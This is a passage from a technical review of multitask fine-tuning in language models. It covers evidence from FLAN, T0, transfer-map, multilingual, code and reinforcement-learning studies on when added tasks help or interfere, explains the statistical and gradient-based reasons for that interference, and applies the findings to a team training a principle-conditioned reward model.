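The results of leaving out sources are some evidence against premise 1. With all six sources weighted equally, the average score on held-in tasks was 64.9. Leaving out the original FLAN datasets, which include several of those tasks, cut it to 55.3. But leaving out any one of four other sources raised it by 0.5 to 2.0 points. Dropping the programming tasks raised it the most, to 66.9, slightly above the 66.4 achieved with all six sources and tuned weights. On MMLU, each of these four omissions lowered the score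 by 0.2 to 0.5 points. So these four sources helped a little with new tasks but slightly lowered scores on tasks the model already had data for.

These ablations compare multitask mixtures with each other, not with a specialist trained on one task. So they can show how to build a mixture, but not whether a developer with plenty of labels for one task should use a mixture.

### From 8 tasks to 1,836

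Longpre and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks, from 8 to the full collection, for five sizes of T5. Every mixture included the held-in evaluation tasks, so the experiment shows how performance on those tasks changes as others are added.

Accuracy on the held-in tasks rose, peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined. Larger models peaked later and declined less. The rise is evidence of positive transfer. The decline is evidence of either interference or each task's shrinking share of the training, and the experiment can't separate the two. This curve comes close to comparison (b), but it starts with a model trained on 8 tasks, so it doesn't show whether the best joint model, at around 200 tasks, would have beaten a specialist.

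Accuracy on MMLU, which was held out, instead rose log-linearly, meaning that each doubling of the number of tasks added about the same number of points. Going from 800 tasks to 1,600 therefore helped about as much as going from 100 to 200, although it took eight times as many new tasks. Only the smallest model did best with fewer tasks than the full collection. These are type (a) results, since the models had no MMLU examples to train on.

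Adding tasks helped throughout the range for a developer who wants a model to handle instructions it has never seen, but a developer who cares about a fixed set of tasks and has data for them didn't need most of the 1,836, and the last thousand or so did slight harm. Longpre and colleagues add that tasks are not interchangeable, and that a model can stop gaining from one source while still gaining from others.

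A team that wants its reward model to accept a newly written principle is like the first developer, while the honesty team, which has 10,000 labels for the one principle it needs, is like the second.

### Fine-tuning Flan-T5 on a single task

The FLAN result that bears most directly on single tasks is the one where Longpre and colleagues used Flan-T5 as a starting point. On each of twelve tasks, they compared three models:

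- T5, fine-tuned on the task;
- Flan-T5, with no further training;
- Flan-T5, fine-tuned on the task.

Seven of the tasks were held in, meaning that Flan-T5's training mixture had included them. Among these were RTE, BoolQ and science questions. The other five were held out: two about whether one sentence follows from another, one about negation, one about medical research and one about how similar two captions are. Each fine-tuning run lasted 100,000 steps, which gave the specialists ample time to reach their best score. Longpre and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and tested the version that did best on separate validation examples.

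Fine-tuned Flan-T5 matched or beat fine-tuned T5 on all twelve tasks. On the held-in tasks it gained between 1.0 and 16.7 points, averaging 6.2. On the five held-out tasks it gained between 0.0 and 2.6 points, averaging 1.3, and on two of them it gained 0.1 or less. The averages are only a rough guide because some tasks are scored by accuracy and others by different measures. Longpre and colleagues averaged over several runs only for tasks with fewer than 1,000 training examples, so the smallest gains are hard to tell from chance.

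Even the gains on held-out tasks may come partly from similar tasks in the training mixture. The mixture included several datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another, and two of the five held-out tasks test the same thing on new material, in one case clinical notes. The 2021 experiments held out whole clusters of similar tasks, so by their standard those two tasks would not have counted as new.

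Flan-T5 also learned faster. Longpre and colleagues plotted the first 200 steps of fine-tuning on the five held-out tasks, and Flan-T5's scores rose well above T5's on each. With 128 examples per step, those 200 steps cover at most 25,600 examples. In their announcement of the work, they suggest that a developer who starts from Flan-T5 may need less training data for the same result. They add that instruction tuning is done once, while every later fine-tuning run benefits.

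These results all belong to comparison (d), so they are about starting points. They don't show that a joint model beats a specialist, because the winning model on each task was trained on that task alone in its last stage of training.

The second model on the list, Flan-T5 with no further training, comes closer to that claim. On the held-in tasks it is a joint model, and comparing it with fine-tuned T5 gives comparison (b). On the held-out tasks it has been trained on no examples of the task, while the fine-tuned T5 has been trained on all of them, so the test is harder than any of the four comparisons. Longpre and colleagues report that Flan-T5 still did better "in some instances", usually where the task had little training data. In the rest, fine-tuned T5 did at least as well, even though it started from the weaker model.

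For the honesty team, the Flan-T5 result supports the compromise of training on all twelve principles first and then fine-tuning on honesty. It gives much less support to training one conditioned model on all twelve and using it for honesty without fine-tuning.

### How much of the gain came from extra training

The doubt in (d) about extra training applies to Flan-T5, because Longpre and colleagues did not compare it with a T5 model given the same amount of further training on ordinary text.

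Extra training on next-word prediction should not account for the difference between Flan-T5 and T5. T5 originally learned to fill in missing pieces of text, and additional steps of ordinary next-word prediction make it easier to adapt. *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* raises these steps as a possible reason why instruction tuning appears to work so well. But Longpre and colleagues started from a version of T5 that had already had this training.

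The ExT5 experiments give a better test, because Aribandi and colleagues trained their model on exactly as much text as T5, about a trillion tokens, but replaced some of the ordinary text with 107 tasks. The smallest model still gained 3.8 points on SuperGLUE. They also tried Flan-T5's order, training a finished T5 for another 200,000 steps on the same tasks before fine-tuning, and it gained only 2.0 points despite the extra training. The tasks themselves must therefore have contributed something, at least in a small model. Raffel and colleagues found no such gain when they matched the amount of training in 2019, but their mixture had far fewer tasks.

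Results from Aribandi and colleagues also ease the worry about unequal tuning. They found that T5 did well with a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.001, while ExT5, their multitask version, did better with a rate ten times smaller. Longpre and colleagues used 0.001 for both T5 and Flan-T5. If Flan-T5 also does better with a smaller rate, this choice favored T5, and the true gain could be somewhat larger than reported.

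These results may carry over poorly to current models. The T5 in these experiments had been trained on few examples of tasks with instructions before fine-tuning. Newer models have probably been trained on much more task-like material by that point, as the comparison by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggests. A developer who starts from such a model already has part of what instruction tuning gave Flan-T5, so the gain in (d) from another broad mixture is probably smaller.

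## Experiments in which added tasks lowered results

In the FLAN experiments, training on more tasks usually improved models' results on new tasks. Other researchers have since found that leaving tasks out can raise accuracy, and that a single task can undo most of the benefit of the others.

### One task against three hundred

T0-3B is a version of T5 with 3 billion parameters that learned more than 300 tasks from written instructions. That figure overstates the variety in its training, because it counts each wording of an instruction as a separate task, and the data came from only 38 datasets. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, compared T0-3B with specialists that had each learned only one of those tasks. The best specialist had trained only on Cosmos QA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require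 common sense. On 11 datasets that neither model had seen, it averaged 54.63%, while T0-3B averaged 51.43%.

Jang and colleagues trained 296 specialists, tested each on the 11 datasets, and picked the one with the highest average on those same datasets. This favors the chosen specialist, because the highest of many scores is partly due to luck. If 296 equally good models had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best would score nearly three points above its true level. Only 7 of the 296 specialists beat T0-3B, so a developer who picked one training task at random would almost certainly have ended up with a worse model.

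A fairer test uses datasets that had no influence on the choice. Jang and colleagues ran the Cosmos QA specialist on 13 datasets from BIG-bench, a collection of difficult tasks. Its lead over T0-3B shrank to 1.29 points, and it lost on seven of the 13 datasets.

They also tried a way of choosing specialists that needs no test labels. For each new dataset, the method takes 32 questions, finds the most similar training example for each, and uses the specialist whose examples come up most often. This beat T0-3B by 2.05 points on the original 11 datasets but lost by 5.37 points on eight tasks that require written answers. The specialist that did best on those eight tasks, one trained to summarize dialogues, scored 9.15 points below T0-3B on the 11 datasets.

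The experiments show that training on one well-chosen task could do about as well on new tasks as T0-3B, which was trained on many. They don't show that training on one task is a better policy in general. Differences in training method probably don't explain the single-task result. The winning specialist was a small set of added weights on a frozen model, but a Cosmos QA specialist with all its weights trained also beat T0-3B, scoring 53.48%.

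On the tasks T0-3B was trained on, the specialists scored 10.4 points higher on average across eight task categories. This is close to comparison (b). Nearly half of the difference came from topic classification, where T0-3B scored 60.0% and the specialists 96.5%. A gap that large may be due to T0-3B having too little training on those datasets rather than to interference from other tasks. Newer models, such as those in the Dialpad experiments, show much smaller gaps.

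### The effect of each task type on every other

The datasets behind T0-3B differ in subject matter as well as in task, so a good or bad result could come from either. In September 2026, Siboni and Rostami reduced this problem by generating all their training examples from one collection of 110 neuroscience papers. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini turn passages into eight types of task:

- definitions;
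- filling in a blank;
- multiple choice with one correct answer;
- multiple choice with several correct answers;
- matching terms to definitions;
- causal explanations;
- multi-hop questions, which require combining two pieces of evidence;
- critiques of a study's methods.

Every run used 6,000 training examples, divided equally among the chosen types. None came from the target type, the one on which the researchers measured accuracy. Training examples came from the 88 oldest papers and test questions from the 22 newest. The researchers did 751 fine-tuning runs on five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They used a second collection, of abstracts about cancer treatment, as a check.

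These are type (a) results because the models had no examples of the target. But they also share a feature with comparison (c), because the budget is fixed and each added type takes examples away from the others.

Siboni and Rostami modeled the accuracy on a target $T$ as a sum of separate effects, one for each type $S$ in the mixture $M$:

$$y_T(M) = \mu_T + \sum_{S \in M} \beta_{S \to T}.$$

Here $\mu_T$ is a constant for the target and $\beta_{S \to T}$ is the effect of adding type $S$. They then subtracted each target's average effect, so a reported effect of +5 means that accuracy rises by five points when that type replaces an average one. They call the full set of effects a transfer map. The table shows part of it for Qwen3-32B, in percentage points.

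| Types A and B | Effect of A on B | Effect of B on A |
|---|---|---|
| A: definitions, B: multi-hop questions | +5.3 | −1.2 |
| A: multi-hop questions, B: causal explanations | +10.7 | +2.6 |
| A: critiques, B: causal explanations | −2.4 | +3.1 |
| A: critiques, B: multi-hop questions | −9.7 | −3.9 |

Training on definitions helped with multi-hop questions, but adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. Of the 28 pairs of types, 14 had clearly different effects in the two directions, and three of those had effects with clearly opposite signs. For Mistral, the counts were 13 and 4.

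Critiques did the most damage, lowering multi-hop accuracy by 9.3 to 11.6 points relative to an average type at every size of Qwen3 and on Mistral. This explains why training on all seven other types had raised Qwen3-32B's multi-hop accuracy only from 20% to 22%. When Siboni and Rostami used the map to choose a mixture, they dropped critiques and both kinds of multiple choice, and accuracy rose to 34%. Most of this gain came from dropping critiques, since a single run that left out only critiques reached 32.1%.

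Dropping types also leaves more examples of each remaining type. The chosen mixture of four types had 1,500 examples of each, compared with 857 in the mixture of seven. This difference is unlikely to explain the gain, because a mixture of five types that included critiques, with 1,200 examples of each, still scored 12.9 points below the chosen mixture.

Siboni and Rostami recorded their predictions before starting the test runs. In the eight cases where dropping something looked best on the map, the predicted change in accuracy was off by 2.3 points on average. Predicting no change would have been off by 6.2. Accuracy rose in six of the eight cases. In the other two, both with causal explanations as the target, it fell by about a point, which could be chance. Accuracy on the other task types was also 2.4 points lower on average with the chosen mixtures.

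Choosing mixtures by the similarity of their text to the target worked poorly in this study, though it would avoid all these runs. On the neuroscience papers, mixtures chosen this way scored 3 to 16 points below the map's mixtures on multi-hop questions and critiques. Similarity is the same in both directions and can't be negative the way transfer can, so it doesn't distinguish similar types that help from those that hurt.

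### How the scoring rule affects these results

The accuracies for written answers come from an automatic rule. A separate model converts each answer and a reference answer into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The answer counts as correct if either the similarity of the two embeddings or the average similarity of the two answers' best-matching sentences is above 0.85. GPT-5-mini wrote the reference answers, and no person judged whether the models' answers were right.

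Under such a rule, a model can lose points for writing in a different style. To check for this, Siboni and Rostami rescored only the one-sentence answers. Qwen3-32B's gain on multi-hop questions hardly changed, from 11.9 points to 11.4, but Mistral's 8.6-point gain on critiques disappeared. With the full mixture, 94.4% of Mistral's critiques were longer than one sentence, compared with 0.2% with the chosen mixture. The gain on critiques may therefore reflect a change of format, but critiques do seem to lower scores on multi-hop questions.

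The effects also carried over better between models than between collections of text. The maps for Qwen3-32B and Mistral correlated at 0.88 on the three reasoning targets, but neither correlated above 0.55 with the map for the cancer abstracts. Critiques were again the most harmful type for multi-hop questions on the cancer abstracts, but dropping them along with causal explanations gained only 3.1 points. The cancer collection was much smaller, which makes its effects harder to measure. Still, a developer can't assume that interference measured on someone else's data will appear in their own.

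### What a rising curve shows

Evidence that more tasks help is usually a curve in which accuracy rises with the number of training tasks. Siboni and Rostami prove that such a curve shows only that added tasks help on average.

Suppose three added training tasks change accuracy on the target task by +6, +4 and −7 points respectively, and these effects add up. The numbers are invented.

| Number of tasks | Effects of the possible mixtures | Average effect |
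|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6, +4, −7 | +1 |
| 2 | +10, −1, −3 | +2 |
| 3 | +3 | +3 |

The average rises by one point, the average of +6, +4 and −7, with every added task. A researcher who plotted only the last column would conclude that more tasks are better and train on all three, gaining 3 points, when the first two tasks alone give a gain of 10.

The curve also can't show whether variety is valuable in itself, beyond what each task contributes. Suppose the three tasks have effects of +5, +3 and −8, and each task also adds a one-point bonus for variety. All three together give +3, and the first two give +10. Effects of +6, +4 and −7 with no bonus would give the same totals for these and every other mixture. No amount of data from such an experiment could reveal whether the bonus exists, because the number of tasks in a mixture is just the sum of the indicators for which tasks are in it.

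In the neuroscience experiments, which types a mixture contained mattered far more than how many. For Qwen3-32B, the types in a mixture explained 77% of the variation in accuracy on mixtures left out of the fit, after removing differences between targets, while the number of types explained 11%. For Mistral, the figures were 75% and less than 1%. When definitions were the target, adding types lowered accuracy on average, from 32.0% with one type to 29.0% with six on Qwen3-32B.

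The same objection applies to the FLAN curves. They show that the tasks in those collections helped with new tasks on average, but many individual tasks could still have done harm. *SMART* (2024) reports that the shape of such a curve also depends on the order in which tasks join the mixture. When its method added the most representative tasks first, performance peaked after a few tasks and declined as more were added.

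Later work on mixture weights also found that treating all tasks equally can be wasteful. In *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* (2025), the best weights for BIG-Bench Hard gave 41.0% with 25,000 training examples, and equal weights gave 35.0%. The same method gained less than three points on five other benchmarks. The optimized mixture in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* uses only 206 of the 309 available tasks.

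Jung and Jung trained on every subset of five tasks and tested on the same five: programming, mathematics, history questions, grammar correction and creative writing. Combining programming and mathematics helped, while programming and creative writing interfered with each other. Their finding that larger datasets favor more tasks has the same ambiguity as the curves. Siboni and Rostami point out that it could just mean that the average effect of an added task depends on the amount of data.

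This design is closer to the honesty team's position. But as in comparison (c), a mixture's lower score could come from having fewer examples of each task.

### Transfer across languages and code tasks

Some tasks can interfere strongly with each other even when the overall effect of training is small and positive. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models on one task in one language at a time, then tested them on four tasks in eleven languages. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment measured how training on one more task affected their performance on other tasks and languages.

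Scores rose by an average of 0.89 points, excluding those for the task and language that a model had just trained on. In the table, which breaks down these results, "harmed" means that a score fell by at least one point.

| What the model was tested on | Mean change | Median change | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, another language | +1.25 | +0.50 | 7.1% |
| Another task, same language | +0.81 | +0.17 | 11.4% |
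| Another task, another language | +0.78 | +0.17 | 9.5% |

The median changes are close to zero, so much of the average comes from a minority of large gains. Results fell more often when the task changed than when the language changed.

Training on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, helped other tasks the most, but TruthfulQA results were also the most likely to fall when the model trained on other tasks. General-knowledge results improved a lot with training on other tasks, though training on general-knowledge questions did little for the rest. This is only weak evidence about the honesty team's case, because answering TruthfulQA's questions is different from judging which of two answers is more honest. Still, it gives the team another reason to check honesty separately.

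These are type (a) results because no model trained on the task it was tested on, except in another language. Haque, Afrin and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Fine-Tuning in Code-Related Tasks*, made the comparison that matters more to a developer who has labels. They trained joint models to write code, summarize it and translate it between programming languages, and compared each model with three specialists of the same size.

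At 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the joint model was about as good as the specialists or better. The smallest models, with 0.5 billion parameters, still produced working code after joint training, but its quality varied more. Haque and colleagues measured quality with tools that look for problems such as poor structure, which simply running the code would not reveal. They trained all the models with LoRA adapters on a compressed base model, so the result may not hold for other fine-tuning methods.

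### Reinforcement learning on several domains

In all the experiments described so far, models learned from examples of good answers. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers can mix problems from several domains, such as mathematics and programming, and here too training on one domain may lower results in another.

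Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found that training both helped and harmed Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024. One of their training sets was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After training on it, the pretrained model's average score on logic puzzles rose from 9.1 to 21.1, but its programming score fell from 67.5 to 29.6. The instruction-tuned version's programming score fell only from 72.9 to 70.5.

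They also combined Countdown with a second set of mathematics problems. The pretrained model then scored 53.8 on Countdown, compared with 76.6 when trained on Countdown alone. The instruction-tuned version again lost much less, falling from 66.9 to 64.8. So two datasets from the same domain can interfere, and the size of the loss can depend on the model's earlier training.

Two studies used a newer model, Qwen3-4B, to compare joint models with specialists. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained on 5,000 problems from each domain. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) used larger datasets, after ordinary fine-tuning on 14 million examples. The table gives one benchmark per domain.

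| Study | Domain | Specialist | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Mathematics | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| | Science | 38.3 | 40.0 |
| | Logic | 88.1 | 95.4 |
| *To Mix or To Merge* | Mathematics | 70.4 | 73.4 |
| | Programming | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| | Science | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| | Following instructions | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| | Using tools | 59.1 | 60.7 |

Joint training helped in five of the eight rows and hurt in three. The losses are all under 2.5 points, and neither study gives error ranges, so some could be due to chance. Across all nine benchmarks in *To Mix or To Merge*, the joint model beat the specialists on six. It lost on both programming benchmarks, and by 0.2 points on one of the two science benchmarks.

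The joint model in that study trained for 1,000 steps across five domains, or about 200 steps per domain, while each specialist trained for 400. Against specialists trained for only 200 steps, the joint model led by an average of 4.15 points. Mixing is the better choice for a developer who has a fixed amount of computing power and needs all five skills.

Yang and colleagues found that training order can change results substantially. Training on mathematics and then science gave 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science, while the reverse order gave 77.8% and 25.4%. Science and logic interfered with each other when the model learned them one after the other, but it did well on both when it learned them together.

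An experiment by Yang and colleagues bears on comparison (d), in which the target comes last. They tested all twelve ordered pairs of four domains, with puzzles as the fourth. In seven pairs, training on the other domain before the target lowered the final score on the target, although several of the losses were small. The largest loss was 7.6 points, for logic after science. Each first stage contained only one domain, whereas the first stage that helped Flan-T5 was a very broad mixture.

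Siboni and Rostami found order effects in ordinary fine-tuning as well. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on definitions after critiques, instead of before, raised its accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9.6 points. They had predicted that putting the more helpful type of data last would always be better, but this held for only one of the five pairs they tested.

The most worrying loss in *To Mix or To Merge* was in the joint model's ability to judge whether its own answers were correct, an ability the researchers had not trained. They showed each model the full reasoning behind its answers. The specialists' average scores ranged from 77.0 to 91.1, and the model they all started from scored 83.3. The joint model scored 58.1, and only 27.5 on tasks about following instructions.

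Given only the final answers, the joint model scored 73.9, level with the weakest specialist and slightly better than the starting model. Combining the five specialists' weights after training, instead of training jointly, also avoided most of the damage, and the combined model scored 82.3 on full reasoning. These results show that training on a mixture of tasks can badly damage a skill developers don't measure, even as it improves most of the skills they do. They don't show that joint training makes a trained judge worse, because none of these models had trained as judges.

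### What survives of premise 1

Premise 1's claim that training on several tasks often improves results holds on average. Added tasks helped on average in the multilingual experiments and for most targets in the neuroscience ones, and joint models often matched or beat specialist models on code and in reinforcement learning. But the claim that training on many tasks never does harm is false. Some tasks reliably lower accuracy on others, and this can happen even when results for the whole mixture are good.

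It is less clear how much harm the honesty team should expect. Training on critiques lowered results on multi-hop questions, and training on Countdown lowered results on programming, but those models had no training examples of the target task. The team has 10,000 honesty comparisons, which might correct most of this kind of harm. In *To Mix or To Merge*, having examples of the target even changed the direction of the result. Training on any one of the other four domains had almost no effect on tool use, but when the mixture included tool-use problems, the joint model beat the specialist. In the 2026 comparisons where both models had examples of the target, most differences were a few points either way.

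This evidence fits a weaker premise, that adding other tasks to a target task's own training data often helps a little and sometimes hurts, depending on the tasks. That makes joint training worth trying, but it is not enough to show that nothing is lost, as the argument concludes. For that, the team would also need to know how the other eleven principles affect honesty in particular.

The team could measure this. Eleven optional principles allow 2,048 mixtures, but if their effects are roughly additive, the team needs to estimate only twelve numbers: one effect for each principle and a constant. Siboni and Rostami got nearly the full benefit of their map from 24 training runs, which took about 22 hours on one graphics processor for the 32-billion-parameter model. Unlike Siboni and Rostami, the team should include its honesty comparisons in every run, since the final reward model will also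 be trained on them.

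## Why tasks help or interfere with one another

Results from language tasks should carry over to a reward model trained on several principles only if their causes are also present there. The simplest explanation for gains and losses is statistical and applies even without a neural network.

### Pooling data from two tasks

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the mean of task 1 and has $n$ measurements of it, each with variance $s^2$. The average of these measurements has an expected squared error of $s^2/n$. The researcher also has $n$ measurements from task 2, which have the same variance but a mean that differs by $d$. Averaging all $2n$ measurements halves the variance of the estimate, to $s^2/2n$. It also shifts the estimate by $d/2$, which adds $d^2/4$ to the squared error. Pooling therefore lowers the error only if

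$$\frac{s^2}{2n} + \frac{d^2}{4} < \frac{s^2}{n}, \quad \text{which means} \quad d^2 < \frac{2s^2}{n}.$$

The table gives some examples for $s = 1$.

| Measurements per task | Difference $d$ | Error without pooling | Error with pooling | Pooling helps if $d$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0075 | 0.141 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00255 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000075 | 0.014 |

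Pooling removes a quarter of the error with 100 measurements per task, but makes the error about 25 times larger with 10,000 measurements per task and the same difference between the tasks. So mixing helps most when the target task has few examples and the other task is similar to it. Noisy labels also favor mixing, because the largest difference $d$ at which pooling still helps grows with the noise $s$.

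More data from task 2 doesn't loosen the limit. With $m$ measurements from task 2, the pooled error is

$$\frac{s^2}{n+m} + \left(\frac{m}{n+m}\right)^2 d^2.$$

As $m$ grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows, so a small amount of data from another task can help even when a large amount hurts. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) reports this pattern for a model that predicted the hardness and electrical resistivity of alloys, with about 800 examples for hardness. As the resistivity data grew from 1,000 to 5,000 examples, the hardness score rose from 0.830 to 0.866, where 1 is a perfect prediction. At 25,000 examples, it had fallen to 0.756.

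The benefit for small datasets also appears in language models. *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (2020) reports that a model trained only on Swahili started out better than one trained on Swahili and a second language. The Swahili-only model then began to overfit, getting worse on new text while still improving on its training text, and the two-language model overtook it.

The exact limits in the table don't apply to a reward model, which learns far more than one number. A reward model conditioned on the principle can also give different answers for two principles, whereas the pooled average has to serve both tasks. But the conditioned model uses many of the same parameters for every principle, so training on one principle can change how it judges by another.

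### Gradient conflict

The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each of the model's parameters increases. A training step moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction. If the step uses task B's gradient $g_B$ and has size $\eta$, the loss on task A changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta \, (g_A \cdot g_B).$$

The inner product $g_A \cdot g_B$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Hoang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition that two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative. When they do, a step that helps B raises the loss on A.

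A model with two parameters might have $g_A = (3, 1)$ and $g_B = (-2, 1)$. The entries for the second parameter have the same sign, but those for the first have opposite signs, and the inner product is $-6 + 1 = -5$. With $\eta = 0.01$, the losses change as follows.

| Gradient used for the step | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| A only | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| B only | +0.05 | −0.05 |
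| Sum of both | −0.05 | 0 |

The joint step helps A half as much as a step on A alone, and B makes no progress.

In an unconditioned reward model, contradictory labels produce the most extreme conflict. If honesty favors answer 1 and empathy favors answer 2, one label pushes the difference between the answers' scores up and the other pushes it down, so their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In a conditioned model, the input includes the principle, so the gradients need not be exactly opposite and the model can learn to satisfy both labels.

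Researchers often compare two gradients by their cosine similarity, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, applied it to the total change that training made to a 1.5-billion-parameter model in each of four domains. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, made large changes that overlapped in direction, and some opposed each other. Reinforcement learning made changes about 250 times smaller and nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities of around 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to their reinforcement learning method, which scores each attempt relative to the average of several attempts at the same problem and so cancels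 whatever the attempts' gradients have in common.

This difference matched the results when the model learned the domains one after another. Supervised training cut its accuracy on logic puzzles from 31% to 9%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 43%. But the difference did not predict the results of mixing the domains. In science, the joint model scored lower than the specialist under both methods, with 38.9% against 43.5% for supervised training and 43.2% against 48.5% for reinforcement learning. The gaps in the other three domains were small enough to be chance. Updates at right angles therefore did not prevent a loss from joint training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that some domains' gradients may have been much larger than others'.

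Tasks can also conflict during reinforcement learning. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients for mathematics and chat and found that they often conflicted. They measured gradients during training rather than the total change at the end, and used a reward model to score the chat answers.

The alloy study is another case of harm without clear conflict. Too much resistivity data lowered the hardness score, even though the gradients for the two tasks were almost perpendicular on average, with a cosine similarity of −0.0002. The sign of the gradients' inner product describes the effect of one small step, but it doesn't show how thousands of steps add up or whether one task's larger gradients dominate training.

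### Limited capacity

Interference could also come from a lack of room. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, analyzes a model that computes one representation $Z$ of each input, a list of numbers that it uses for every task. Let $I(Z; Y_t)$ be the number of bits of information that $Z$ gives about the label for task $t$, and let $C$ be the most information about the input that $Z$ can hold. Then for $T$ tasks,

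$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(Z; Y_t) \le C + R,$$

where $R$ is the redundancy of the labels, the amount by which the sum of their separate information exceeds the information in all of them together.

Suppose two tasks have yes-or-no labels, with both answers equally likely, and $Z$ can hold one bit. If the labels are independent, $R$ is 0 and the total is at most one bit, although predicting both labels perfectly takes two. If the labels are always the same, $R$ is 1 and one bit is enough for both tasks. So when a representation is already full, adding unrelated tasks must hurt at least one task, but adding redundant tasks need not.

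Khan then gives each task some private features of its own. If those for task $t$ can hold $C_t$ bits beyond what $Z$ already holds, the limit rises to

$$C + \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t + R.$$

These are upper limits, so they can prove that some interference is unavoidable but not that training will reach the limit. They also matter less for a conditioned reward model, because its representation can depend on the principle in the input and so doesn't have to hold the verdicts for all twelve principles at once.

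Khan's experiments only partly support capacity as the cause. In one, Khan fine-tuned BERT-base, a small model from 2018, to detect twelve emotions in the same texts, which resembles labeling the same answers by twelve principles. One version used a single adapter for all the emotions. The other grouped emotions with similar gradients and gave each group its own adapter, keeping the total rank the same as the single adapter's. The scores are the probability that the model ranks a text with the emotion above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

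| Total rank | One shared adapter | Adapters for groups |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.708 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.734 | 0.804 |
| 32 | 0.682 | 0.813 |

Grouping helped a lot, but quadrupling the shared adapter's rank didn't. If limited capacity had been the main problem, the larger adapter should have done better. Conflicting gradients or unsuitable training settings more likely explain the shared adapter's low scores.

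### Components that two tasks share

Researchers can also examine which parts of a model each task uses. Li, Sen and colleagues did this in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), using four models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. They studied sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets for each task. For every connection between two components, they estimated how much the model's output would change if that connection carried information from a corrupted input, such as a review without its emotional words. They kept the 400 most important connections for each dataset.

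They then fine-tuned each model on one dataset and tested it on datasets for the other two tasks. Performance usually fell, and it fell further when the two datasets shared more of their important connections. For GPT-2 Small, the smallest model, the correlation between this overlap and the drop in performance was 0.5 across 24 pairs of datasets. The correlation was also positive for the other three models.

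To test whether the shared components caused the losses, Li and colleagues froze them and fine-tuned only the rest of the model. In all nine cases, the model did better on the other task than after ordinary fine-tuning, by 2% to 84%. This supports the idea that the shared components played a causal role, but Li and colleagues didn't test freezing the same number of other components, so some of the benefit may come from changing less of the model.

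The same amount of overlap between tasks can help or hurt. Llama-3.2-1B's score on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, nearly tripled after training on another question-answering dataset but fell by 53% after training on the sentiment of Yelp reviews. The overlap with CoQA was about 31% in both cases. Tasks seem to affect each other through the components they share, helping when they need similar changes to those components and hurting when they don't.

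Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that 15 language tasks mostly relied on the same parameters. For most of these parameters, the tasks' gradients had the same sign, which means the tasks pushed them in the same direction.

All the losses Li and colleagues measured are type (a) results. In joint training, the target task's gradients would counteract harmful changes to the components that task uses.

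### Changing the mixture or the gradients

The cheapest remedy is to change the mixture weights. In the pooling example, the researcher could give task 2's average a weight of $w$ and task 1's a weight of $1-w$. The error is smallest when

$$w = \frac{s^2/n}{2s^2/n + d^2}.$$

With 10,000 measurements per task and $d = 0.1$, the best weight for task 2 is about 1%, and using it lowers the error by about 1%. Equal weights made the error 25 times larger. With the right weight, the second task can't hurt in this example, but the gain may be tiny, and the researcher has to know roughly how far apart the tasks are to choose that weight.

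Real models don't always behave so well. When Cai and colleagues trained models on a mix of mathematics and chat, the mathematics score rose steadily with the share of mathematics, but even at 90% it was lower than that of a model trained only on mathematics.

Gradient methods change each training step instead. PCGrad, a widely used method from 2020, removes from each task's gradient the part that opposes the other task's gradient. In the two-parameter example, it changes $g_A$ from $(3, 1)$ to $(1, 2)$ and $g_B$ from $(-2, 1)$ to $(-0.5, 1.5)$, so each new gradient is perpendicular to the other task's original one. A step along the sum of the new gradients, $(0.5, 3.5)$, lowers A's loss by 0.05, as before, and now also lowers B's by 0.025.

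However, $(0.5, 3.5)$ equals $1.5\,g_A + 2\,g_B$. A developer could have taken the same step by giving the tasks weights of 1.5 and 2. With two tasks, a PCGrad step is always a reweighted version of the ordinary one, so it can beat fixed weights only if the best weights change during training. When the gradients are at right angles, PCGrad does not change them. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) points out that any difference in their sizes therefore remains.

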